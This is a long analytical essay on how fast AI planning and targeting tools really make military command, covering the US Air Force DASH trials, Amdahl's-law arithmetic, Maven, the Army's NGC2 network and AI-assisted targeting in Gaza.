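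Advocates of speed have a strong argument that some attacks don't leave time for human review. In *The Autonomous Battlefield and Why the U.S. Military Isn't Ready for It*, Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous systems to fight in large coordinated groups, and predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Army Technology's *Just five minutes tactical decision time in Ukraine* quotes an expectation that "everything will be in milliseconds". An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, suggests that putting people into machine-speed decision systems could stop the systems from working properly.

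The reply is correct about incoming weapons. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will hit in 100 seconds. If the ship's interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact, the captain has 70 seconds to decide. A captain who is still thinking after that has in effect decided to hold fire, and the missile will hit the ship if it is real.

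Waiting can be useful, though, until the 70 seconds are up. If the crew needs 40 seconds to identify the track by hand, it has 30 left to check the result. If software identifies the track in five seconds, the crew has 65 seconds to check, more than twice as long, provided that the captain doesn't feel obliged to fire as soon as the label appears. It would also help if the screen showed how many seconds remained before the last useful moment to fire.

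Fifty drones arriving together are harder to deal with, because 65 seconds for 50 tracks leaves 1.3 seconds each, too little for anyone to check a track properly. A person can contribute only by deciding beforehand what the system may shoot at, in which area, and when it must stop. Lawyers, allies and neighbouring units can help write those rules, because there can be days to do it. The officer on duty then has to know which rules are in force. The battalion's tactical director evidently did not know this when a Patriot battery shot down the American F/A-18.

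This is a good argument for fast, largely automatic defences against missiles and drones. It doesn't apply to most of what commanders and staffs use AI for, such as choosing tomorrow's targets or planning next month's offensive. The argument is weaker even for the four trucks under the trees than for the missile. If they drive away while the brigade is checking whose they are, the drone will have to look for them again.

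## What AI planning tools have achieved in Air Force trials

Most of the public evidence on how fast AI can plan comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since April 2025. Wherever the Air Force has published figures, the tools were much faster than people, and in one trial the best tool's plans were also twice as likely to be sound. The Air Force has published much less about how long people need to check those plans, which reduces the time a commander saves by using the tools.

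The trials follow roughly the same routine, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force watch them, then spend up to two weeks writing software to help with one part of the job. The battle managers test early versions and tell the programmers what to fix, then fight a similar simulated battle with the finished software.

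The Air Force took the three decisions tested in its 2025 trials from its Transformational Model, a 2022 scheme that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how the three follow one another. If the target were the four trucks under the trees, DASH 1 would cover what the force could and should do about them, DASH 2 which weapon to use, and DASH 3 whatever else the strike needed, such as a route, a tanker aircraft and jamming of enemy radar.

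### DASH 1 and DASH 2

Four companies and one Air Force team wrote the tools for DASH 1, and American and Canadian battle managers used them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Average decision time fell sevenfold when people had the tools. The software also dealt with more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with errors "on par with human error". If this means the error rate stayed the same while the valid answers tripled, the wrong answers tripled too. The battle managers had also already fought one similar battle, so practice may explain some of the gain, though surely not the whole sevenfold drop in decision time.

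For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools that rank the weapons available for a target. This is slow for people because one strike may need weapons from two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes an airman who needed about ten minutes without AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials. He told reporters that people made three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools made ten in "roughly eight seconds". The task was to match weapons to targets, which is somewhat narrower than the word "plans" suggests.

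Some of the plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. The software hadn't invented anything, so "hallucinations" is the wrong word for this mistake. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts DASH, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data.

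Days before the general spoke, Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, had described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The two accounts can both be true, because Henley's official account compares the tools with people, whose plans also fail, while the general was asking whether a commander could use every plan on the list. If 70 per cent of both human and machine plans are valid, three human plans will include about one bad plan, and ten machine plans will include about three. The tools also differed in quality. Henley mentions one whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and says a single change to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90 per cent.

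Even at equal error rates, the software's errors can be more dangerous, because a commander can often guess where a tired lieutenant will go wrong but has little idea where two-week-old software will. The general blamed the short schedule, which left no time to build in "checks and balances", and said a tool for real use would take longer to write.

### DASH 3

DASH 3 took place in September 2025, with seven teams of programmers and with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. They worked on problems ranging from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers also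 watched for hallucinations and saw none.

The result is impressive, but the comparison favoured the machines. Colonel Ohlund acknowledged this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under pressure and gave them an hour of problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered parts of it. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew.

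The software received the same briefing, but the best tool's maker had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. The one-minute planning time presumably excludes this work. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the guidance changed.

The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the typical person, so some of the best tool's lead may be luck. For example, if all seven tools produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between the best tool's 97 per cent and the battle managers' 48 per cent. But an air force that bought the winning tool should expect somewhat less than 97 per cent of its plans to be viable, and the best crew of battle managers presumably did better than 48 per cent.

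Weather is a more serious gap, because it had caused errors in earlier trials. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus". Either way, the 97 per cent figure is poor evidence that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

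The headline figures also compare software alone with people alone. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, predicts in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either alone. She may be right, but Guo and colleagues found experiments in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time and its user 48 per cent, the user's corrections could easily make the plans worse.

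DASH 3 is decent evidence that a good tool with well-prepared data can beat a stressed and fairly inexperienced crew on problems new to the crew, which matters because armies do send such crews to war. It is not evidence that the tool would beat experienced planners at their usual work. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that they had performed only one of the 13 steps needed to produce a plan that a force could carry out.

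### The trials of 2026

The Air Force linked three of those steps in May 2026, in the combined trial called MASH. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools, so each tool started from the previous one's output. Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but completed five or six with the tools. Frost reported that the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week, but the official account gives no error rate.

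Error rates matter more when tools are chained together. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, three steps will all be right 91 per cent of the time (0.97³), and all 13 steps 67 per cent (0.97¹³). This crudely assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that any one of them ruins the plan, but the accuracy of one step clearly doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole plan.

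*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), published in September, reported on the next DASH, which took place in July 2026. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the battle. Software measured each run as it happened and showed the results to battle managers and programmers at once. The official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund wants future trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would make the trials more realistic, but would also make it harder to agree on which plans are viable.

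The laboratory has collected data on performance and workload but does not seem to have published a technical report on any of the trials. The figures therefore come from Air Force officers and press releases, and outsiders can't tell how many plans the judges scored or what they counted as viable.

### Speed with and without the person

The published speed-ups range from about five to 400, largely because they measure different things.

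| Trial | What the figure compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Average decision time, people with tools against people alone | 7 times |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations, according to Ohlund | 16 times |
| DASH 2 | One set of plans, 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 120 times |
| DASH 2 | One plan, 0.8 seconds against 5.3 minutes | 400 times |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action, under 1 minute against 19 | Over 19 times |
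| MASH | Taskings that one captain's team finished | 5 or 6 times |

(Ohlund's own phrase for DASH 3, "up to 90% faster", would mean only ten times.)

In DASH 1 and MASH, people working with the tools were reported to be five to seven times faster. The larger figures seem to cover only the software's running time. The evidence from DASH 1 and MASH is limited to two figures, one of them a single captain's recollection, but it suggests that people still spend a good deal of time reading, choosing and checking after the software has finished. A speed-up of five to seven times is still a large improvement, and a commander should plan around that figure rather than 400.

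### The time it takes to check the plans

The tools in DASH 2 saved just under 16 minutes per set of plans. If an officer has to check all ten and each check takes c minutes, the time left over is

15.9 − 10c minutes

This reaches zero when c is about 1.6 minutes, or 95 seconds. An officer might manage that for one weapon and one target if the screen shows the range, the weather and the position of friendly troops. An officer is much less likely to manage it for a strike with supporting aircraft, especially if the error is an omission from the plan.

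A careful officer would arguably check the staff's three plans as well. If each check takes c minutes, the total is 16 + 3c minutes for people and about 0.1 + 10c for the tools, so the tools are faster as long as each check takes less than about 2.3 minutes. The Air Force has published no checking times for any DASH trial.

Officers who need only one workable plan can spend much less time checking if they review the plans one at a time and stop at the first sound one. If 70 per cent are valid, they will need 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, checks on average, so the tool saves time unless each check takes more than 11 minutes. Saving time is therefore quite easy when officers need one good plan, and much harder when the commander wants a full set of reliable options, which is what Ohlund hopes to offer.

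A longer list also seems to protect against bad plans. If each plan has a 70 per cent chance of being valid and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three is sound is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3 per cent

A longer list of plans helps an officer only if they can tell which plans are sound. An officer who picks at random will get a sound plan 70 per cent of the time, however long the list is. A hurried check improves those odds only modestly. If it passes nine in ten of the sound plans but also half of the unsound ones, then out of 100 plans it will pass 63 sound ones and 15 unsound ones, so 81 per cent of the plans that pass will be sound.

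The errors were probably not independent either. One change to the algorithm would have raised that tool's rate of valid plans in DASH 2 from about 70 per cent to over 90, so roughly two-thirds of its errors had the same cause. Suppose this fault ruined every plan for about 22 per cent of the problems, say those with cloud over the target, and 90 per cent of plans for the other problems were valid. The overall rate would still be 70 per cent, but the chance of finding a valid plan among three would be about 78 per cent, instead of the 97 per cent expected if errors were independent. Asking for more plans would hardly raise it.

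In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. This is less useful than it sounds, because an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to look through one tool's output.

The tools rank their recommendations, so officers aren't expected to read them all. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes an arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and prioritises the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. The officer then depends on the ranking. If the software has no data on cloud cover, it may well rank the infrared weapon first. The most useful accuracy figure for such a tool would be how often its top-ranked plan was sound, but the Air Force hasn't released one.

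### Whether trust rose to the right level

Henley said battle managers in DASH 3 started out sceptical and came to trust the tools more as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had doubted that software could handle such a nuanced task, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and "a good foundation". Frost says operators told her they would love to have the tools tomorrow.

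Participants were probably right to trust the tools more, at least if they used the best one. Someone who doubts software at first should trust it more after it proves right 97 per cent of the time. But the same rise in trust would be a mistake for a tool that ignores the weather, and the published accounts do not link each participant's trust to the performance of the tool they used.

Trust might also have risen for reasons unrelated to the quality of the plans. The tools were easy to use and saved effort. The operators had helped to design them, and people tend to like what they have helped to make. In DASH 2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. But a reason such as "closest aircraft with a suitable weapon" sounds just as convincing when there is cloud over the target. If the operators also checked the plans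 less as their trust grew, they would have been more exposed to automation bias, and a count of the plans they produced would not show this.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a flight-simulator study from the training company CAE, comes closer to a test of calibration. In the study, 14 military pilots and 14 novices flew an F-16 simulator and directed a group of drones against enemy air defences. On each mission the drones found five possible targets, some of them decoys, and a tablet showed a confidence score for each. Participants could check a score by opening the individual drones' sensor data, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission. After each decision they learned whether they had been right. Because Scielzo and Lin controlled whether the scores were accurate or misleading, they could see whether trust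 fell when it should have and whether participants checked the scores before firing.

The Air Force could do something similar by planting known errors in the plans and counting how many the battle managers catch. It may not need a new trial to find out whether trust was badly calibrated in DASH 3. DASH 3 had seven tools, presumably of different quality, and if operators trusted the worst as much as the best, they were wrong about at least one of them.

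## When AI tools speed the flow of information through a command

The Air Force trials mostly timed single steps, such as matching weapons to a target. A commander cares about the total time from the first report to the order, and a planning tool may leave most of that time unchanged. Speeding up one step therefore usually speeds up the command as a whole far less, and factors that have little to do with AI can erase even that gain.

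### Reports going up, guidance coming down

Information moves through a command in two directions. Reports go up, and each headquarters condenses them, so hundreds of sightings in a brigade's area may reach the corps as one paragraph. Guidance comes down, and each headquarters makes it more specific. A corps orders its divisions to hold a river line, and a captain is eventually ordered to guard a particular bridge from six o'clock.

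Matei and Reed want software to help with both. In their example, a battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets one message that the main supply route is cut, with a recommended alternative. In a French design they describe, the commander first names three to five questions whose answers would affect the most important decisions, and the software checks incoming reports for those answers. A damaged bridge can set off an alert automatically. A harder question, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture, goes to people working with the software.

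They argue that information flows should be deliberately unequal, with a lot of detail going up the chain of command and little coming down. They cite research on information overload, which found that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse.

This is sensible, but a captain who gets one message about the supply route doesn't know what was in the other 39. Under mission command, the captain chooses the means, and can't choose well between routes after seeing only the recommended one. The Pentagon's AI chief has praised Maven for nearly the opposite quality, that it gives the operator and the President the same view. A short message with links to the reports behind it would give the captain most of both benefits, if the links work and the captain has time to open them.

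### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a division takes 60 minutes to turn a report into an order, and 24 of those minutes are staff work, such as merging reports and writing the order. The other 36 go on waiting for decisions, getting messages through and talking to neighbouring units. A tool that does the staff work ten times faster cuts it to 2.4 minutes, so the whole cycle takes

36 + 2.4 = 38.4 minutes

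The division is now 60 ÷ 38.4 = 1.56 times as fast, not ten times. A rival without AI that has three levels of command and spends 12 minutes at each needs 36 minutes, so it still finishes first. Even if a better tool cut the staff work to zero minutes, the division would need 36 minutes and would only match the rival.

In general, if the tool speeds up a share f of the cycle by a factor of s, then

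speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer. The share f usually matters more than the speed of the tool.

| Share of the cycle the tool works on | Tool 10 times faster | Tool 100 times faster | Tool takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
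| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |

Removing levels of command can save more time than adding software. If the division's 60 minutes consist of five levels at 12 minutes each, removing two levels cuts the total to 36 minutes without any software. Doing both cuts it to about 23. However, the removed levels may have been catching mistakes, so removing them also carries a risk.

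Matei and Reed cite a simulation by systems-engineering students at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time from sensing a target to shooting at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, a speed-up of 1.43. Published results of about this size are easy to find for whole cycles. The famous figure for Maven, a cut in image analysis from 12 hours to under a minute, covers only one step. If that step took half of a 24-hour cycle, the strike would still come about 12 hours after the picture was taken.

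The US military's cycle for planning air strikes shows the same thing on a larger scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, breaks down the 72-hour cycle. Setting objectives takes 12 hours, and choosing targets takes 24. Matching weapons and aircraft to the targets takes 30 hours, 12 of which overlap with target selection. Writing the order takes 6 hours, and another 12 pass before the day of flying begins.

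Software is expected to cut the time it takes to schedule aircraft from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, and to produce the order at the push of a button, leaving only the review. If that saved 12 hours on the schedule and 5 on the order, the cycle would shrink from 72 hours to 55, making it about 1.3 times as fast, but the strikes would still come more than two days after the guidance.

Flexibility may matter more than speed in planning air strikes. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before flying starts, because one late target can force changes throughout the schedule. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Software that could rework the schedule overnight would have addressed his complaint, even if the full cycle still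 took 72 hours.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Advocates of Maven often cite a comparison from Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US history. The study describes how the corps, a US Army corps that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises.

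The gain was therefore in staff. To match a performance is to do about as well, and Probasco gave no time for either cell.

Later accounts have changed the claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still describe a saving in people, but they write that the 2003 work required "a team of 2,000", which blurs the difference between a cell and its supporting staff. Kahn and colleagues, citing the 2024 study, write that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 ÷ 20 is 100, a ratio of people probably became a ratio of time in the retelling. A commander who relied on Kahn and colleagues' account would expect targeting to be a hundred times faster, but the original evidence doesn't show that it was faster.

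Even the staff comparison is inexact, because the 2003 cell was fighting a war and the corps was firing at practice targets. Probasco does not define "performance" and omits operational details because the system was in use. The figure of 20 also seems to exclude people the corps depended on. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

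It is still plausible that Maven let a much smaller cell do comparable work. That would be valuable in itself, since the war in Ukraine has shown that large headquarters are vulnerable, as Matei and Reed point out. But a small staff has few people to take over if the software fails, a risk that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge.

Army leaders now hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, which is enough time to look at a picture but hardly enough to ask anyone about it.

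### Shared formats and working links

A tool can only combine data that it can reach and read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting such data is the main obstacle to wider use of AI in planning, ahead of writing the software. In their example, a tool is planning to send four long-range missiles against a target and finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. Only the squadron knows whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile, so somebody has to call and ask, which delays a plan that took seconds to compute.

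Much of this information sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep for themselves. The Army's ammunition reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Pentagon leaders called for common data standards twenty years ago and have repeated the call since. The services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their units, but have made little progress in sharing data on trucks, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. The owners of the data have some reasonable worries about sharing it, for example that outsiders will misread it.

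Some military systems can share data with each other. Maven exchanges data directly with the system that controls Army artillery, so nobody has to retype a target's coordinates. Matei and Reed report that Ukraine's Delta system proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries in a NATO trial in July 2024.

### Checks that take less time than the work

The Air Force trials showed how quickly checking can use up the time a planning tool saves, and the checks add up along a chain of command. The tool in the 60-minute example saved 21.6 minutes. If each of five levels adds more than about 4.3 minutes to the checking it already did, the command is slower than it was without the tool.

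*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that people under time pressure struggle to verify an AI tool's recommendations independently. They may also stop trying to check them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will assume the system "already cross-checks everything", although it could make cross-checking easier by putting the sources in one place.

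Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They were showing temporal specificity, which means adjusting trust as a tool's performance changes over time. This is much easier to do with image labels than with campaign plans.

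### Authority where the information arrives

If a report reaches someone who isn't allowed to act on it, that person has to pass it to someone who is. Suppose a tool cuts the time a report takes to reach a company from ten minutes to one, and the company then waits 20 minutes for permission to fire. The total falls from 30 minutes to 21, and the company spends 20 of those minutes waiting.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the armed forces also change who decides and who checks. The 18th Airborne Corps mostly kept those roles the same. Its version of Maven sends a strike request through the existing chain of approval and shortens each step without removing any. Ukraine's drone units, which can strike without asking a higher headquarters, are the clearest example of such a change in roles.

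Companies can have that authority and still benefit from what the higher levels know. For example, a brigade could check a marked area for friendly patrols and protected buildings, then tell a company in advance that it may fire anywhere inside the area until noon. AI tools could help by redrawing the area whenever a patrol moves and warning the company at once. But the company would have to stop firing if the link failed, because its map might be out of date.

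### Caveats that survive summarising

Most reports carry some qualification, such as "seen through smoke" or "one source only". If each of four levels keeps a caveat 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it reaches the top is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

About one such report in three will therefore look more certain to the commander than it did to its writer. If each level kept 98 per cent of caveats, 92 per cent would reach the commander.

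Software could reduce or worsen the loss of caveats as reports are summarized up the chain of command. A commander who can open the original report doesn't have to rely on summaries. But people at different levels tend to omit different things, while a language model used at every level may consistently omit the same kind of caveat. If the model omits a caveat at the first level, later levels won't have it to pass on.

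On 31 May 1916, an officer at the British Admiralty in London asked its codebreakers where the German flagship's call sign was, and they correctly answered that it was in port. They also knew that the German admiral used a different call sign at sea, but the officer hadn't asked about that. Without this caveat, the Admiralty told Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, that the German flagship was still in harbour, and he believed it. A few hours later the two fleets were fighting at Jutland. That night the Admiralty sent Jellicoe a correct report of the German course, but he disregarded it, partly because the earlier mistake had made him trust the Admiralty's reports less.

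A caveat is safer as a separate field in the data than as a phrase in a sentence. NATO's "not for targeting" tag is such a field, so software can act on it even if nobody reads it. Forces could also record a report's age and number of sources as fields. An analyst's vague feeling that something is wrong may be the most useful caveat, but it is harder to record this way.

### Jamming and planted data

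An enemy will try to cut the links that carry this information. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises US forces to assume that jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons will disrupt their systems. It suggests that AI could help forces piece together fragmentary information, but warns that the technology has advanced faster than the testing and training that would justify trusting it in those conditions.

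Condensing reports should help when links are poor, as Matei and Reed argue, because a line of text can get through when video can't. But the headquarters then has the label "four ammunition trucks" and no picture to check it against, so poor links make officers more dependent on the tool when they are least able to verify its output.

Using the links also puts units at risk of attack. According to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026), the war in Ukraine has shown that even very small signals can lead to an attack on a unit within minutes. A headquarters that constantly updates its shared map may be revealing its location to the enemy.

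The enemy can also leave the communication links intact and send false information through them. In 1944 Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent reports to German intelligence from 27 invented agents. His reports helped persuade German commanders to keep strong forces near Calais after the Allies had landed in Normandy. A fusion tool that counted reports would have found strong agreement among those agents. It needs to count independent origins instead, which is difficult if the enemy is hiding that the reports share one.

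### Permission to share with allies

A message can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, but it may then wait while someone decides whether an ally can read it. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, examines four ways AI tools could help allies fight together: building a common map, supporting targeting decisions, clearing information for release to foreigners, and translating. It finds advantages in each, but concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic.

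Each government in a coalition may restrict what its troops and information can be used for, and coalition staffs have tracked these restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets". Software could apply them far more quickly than a person can. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that it could produce a version of the daily air order for each partner, leaving out whatever that partner isn't allowed to see. But the software needs a rule to apply, and often the governments haven't agreed on one. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), a NATO official said that the alliance's 32 members currently share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

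The rules can get complicated. Marco Criscuolo, another NATO official, described the problem in The Strategist as having three axes: five domains of operation, three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations, not counting differences in which of the 32 countries is asking.

NATO's adoption of Maven shows that bureaucratic delays can be shortened. Security approval can take 18 months on American networks, according to CSET, but NATO's Maven had initial approval after six months and full approval after a year. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that some 550 people have used it in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre. Maven can limit what users see according to their role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

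The political part may be getting harder. CSET reports a backlash in allied countries against deals with American suppliers such as Palantir, and says Washington's actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about relying on these suppliers. Several governments want "sovereign AI" that they control. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, and in particular without American models.

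That would protect them from losing access in a crisis. It could also bring back incompatible formats and would make trust harder to calibrate. A Dutch officer who receives a target from a Polish model needs to know how often that model is wrong, but Poland may consider the error rate secret.

### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is testing most of these conditions at once in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its programme to replace an ageing battlefield network. NGC2 has four layers: transport (radio and satellite links), infrastructure (computers), data, and applications. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

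In an early live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers using NGC2 fired 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the older system. Anduril wrote afterwards that the crews on the older system struggled with delays while those using NGC2 were "firing digitally in seconds". This is a supplier's account of its own product, and "in seconds" presumably refers to the time taken to send the order to the guns, not the time taken to decide what to hit.

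That same September, an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo about the prototype's security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessing. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk".

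Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior called the memo part of a process for finding and fixing such problems, which is fair, since a prototype is the right place to find them.

Still, the episode shows how speed and security can conflict. NGC2 is meant to remove barriers between separate systems, but some of those barriers also kept intruders out. An enemy who got into the prototype could have planted a false report for everyone to see, and without a log the Army would have struggled to find out who entered it. Officers would then have had no good way to decide which other reports to believe.

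The Army has since tightened its procedures. An official quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) says every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a series of trials with the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions since September 2025. The largest was in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Senior officials called it a success, but Lawrence reports that some hardware had problems in the heat.

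The Army is already expanding the programme. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) names I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, as the first unit to benefit from the new contract. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September but is still waiting for the data and application layers, so it has better links without the shared data that the whole design depends on.

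*GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office has asked for a detailed schedule and a long-term cost estimate. According to Executive Gov, the Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions with NGC2 within five years, at two or three a year, though at two a year it would take five and a half. For much of that time, a division with NGC2 may have a neighbour without it, and reports between the two will presumably travel through older systems.

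### Flooding and interference

When a tool speeds up one step, work piles up at the next. Suppose a brigade's legal adviser can review six targets an hour, and the staff used to propose five, so the brigade got an answer on each within minutes. With a new tool, the staff proposes 30 an hour. After one hour, 24 targets are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait four hours for review.

The brigade could add advisers, have the tool propose only its six most important targets, or press the adviser to work five times faster. The last option is the easiest and the most dangerous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate the time and people that judgement still requires.

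The commander can also become the bottleneck. If every subordinate headquarters can send a polished recommendation in a minute, the commander will get more of them, each apparently ready to sign. The French design's limit of three to five questions is a good defence, but the questions need regular review, because a commander who has asked only about bridges may not be told that the enemy is crossing by boat.

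Senior officers who micromanage tactical decisions can also use up the time saved. If the captain in the 60-minute example now waits for a general's opinion in one case out of three, and each opinion takes 30 minutes to arrive, the average delay rises by 10 minutes, which cancels nearly half of the tool's gain. If the captain waits in about three cases out of four, the command is slower than it was before it had the tool.

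Maven's limits on what each user sees could in principle keep live feeds away from people who don't need them, but a general can usually have those limits lifted. Matei and Reed suggest finding bottlenecks by time-stamping every stage between detecting a target and acting on it. If the stamps also recorded whose answer each request was waiting for, generals could see how much of the delay they caused.

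## AI-assisted targeting in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

No army has published time stamps like these from a war. Outsiders know about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran mostly from officials who praise their own systems and unnamed people who criticise them. Both groups agree that the tools produce targets much faster than people used to and that people still approve the strikes, but they disagree about how much that approval is worth. On the evidence so far, its worth depends more on how many mistakes superiors accept and how quickly they want targets than on how much individual officers trust the software.

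### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least four digital tools to plan operations and choose targets in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). One tracks mobile phones to monitor whether residents have left an area. Another, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a listed person's phone reaches a particular place, often the family home. Only some of Israel's tools use AI, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

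Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Kochavi is a named source with direct knowledge, but his figure counts all proposed targets, whether or not they were sound.

The best-known account of Lavender relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army had approved the list for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct.

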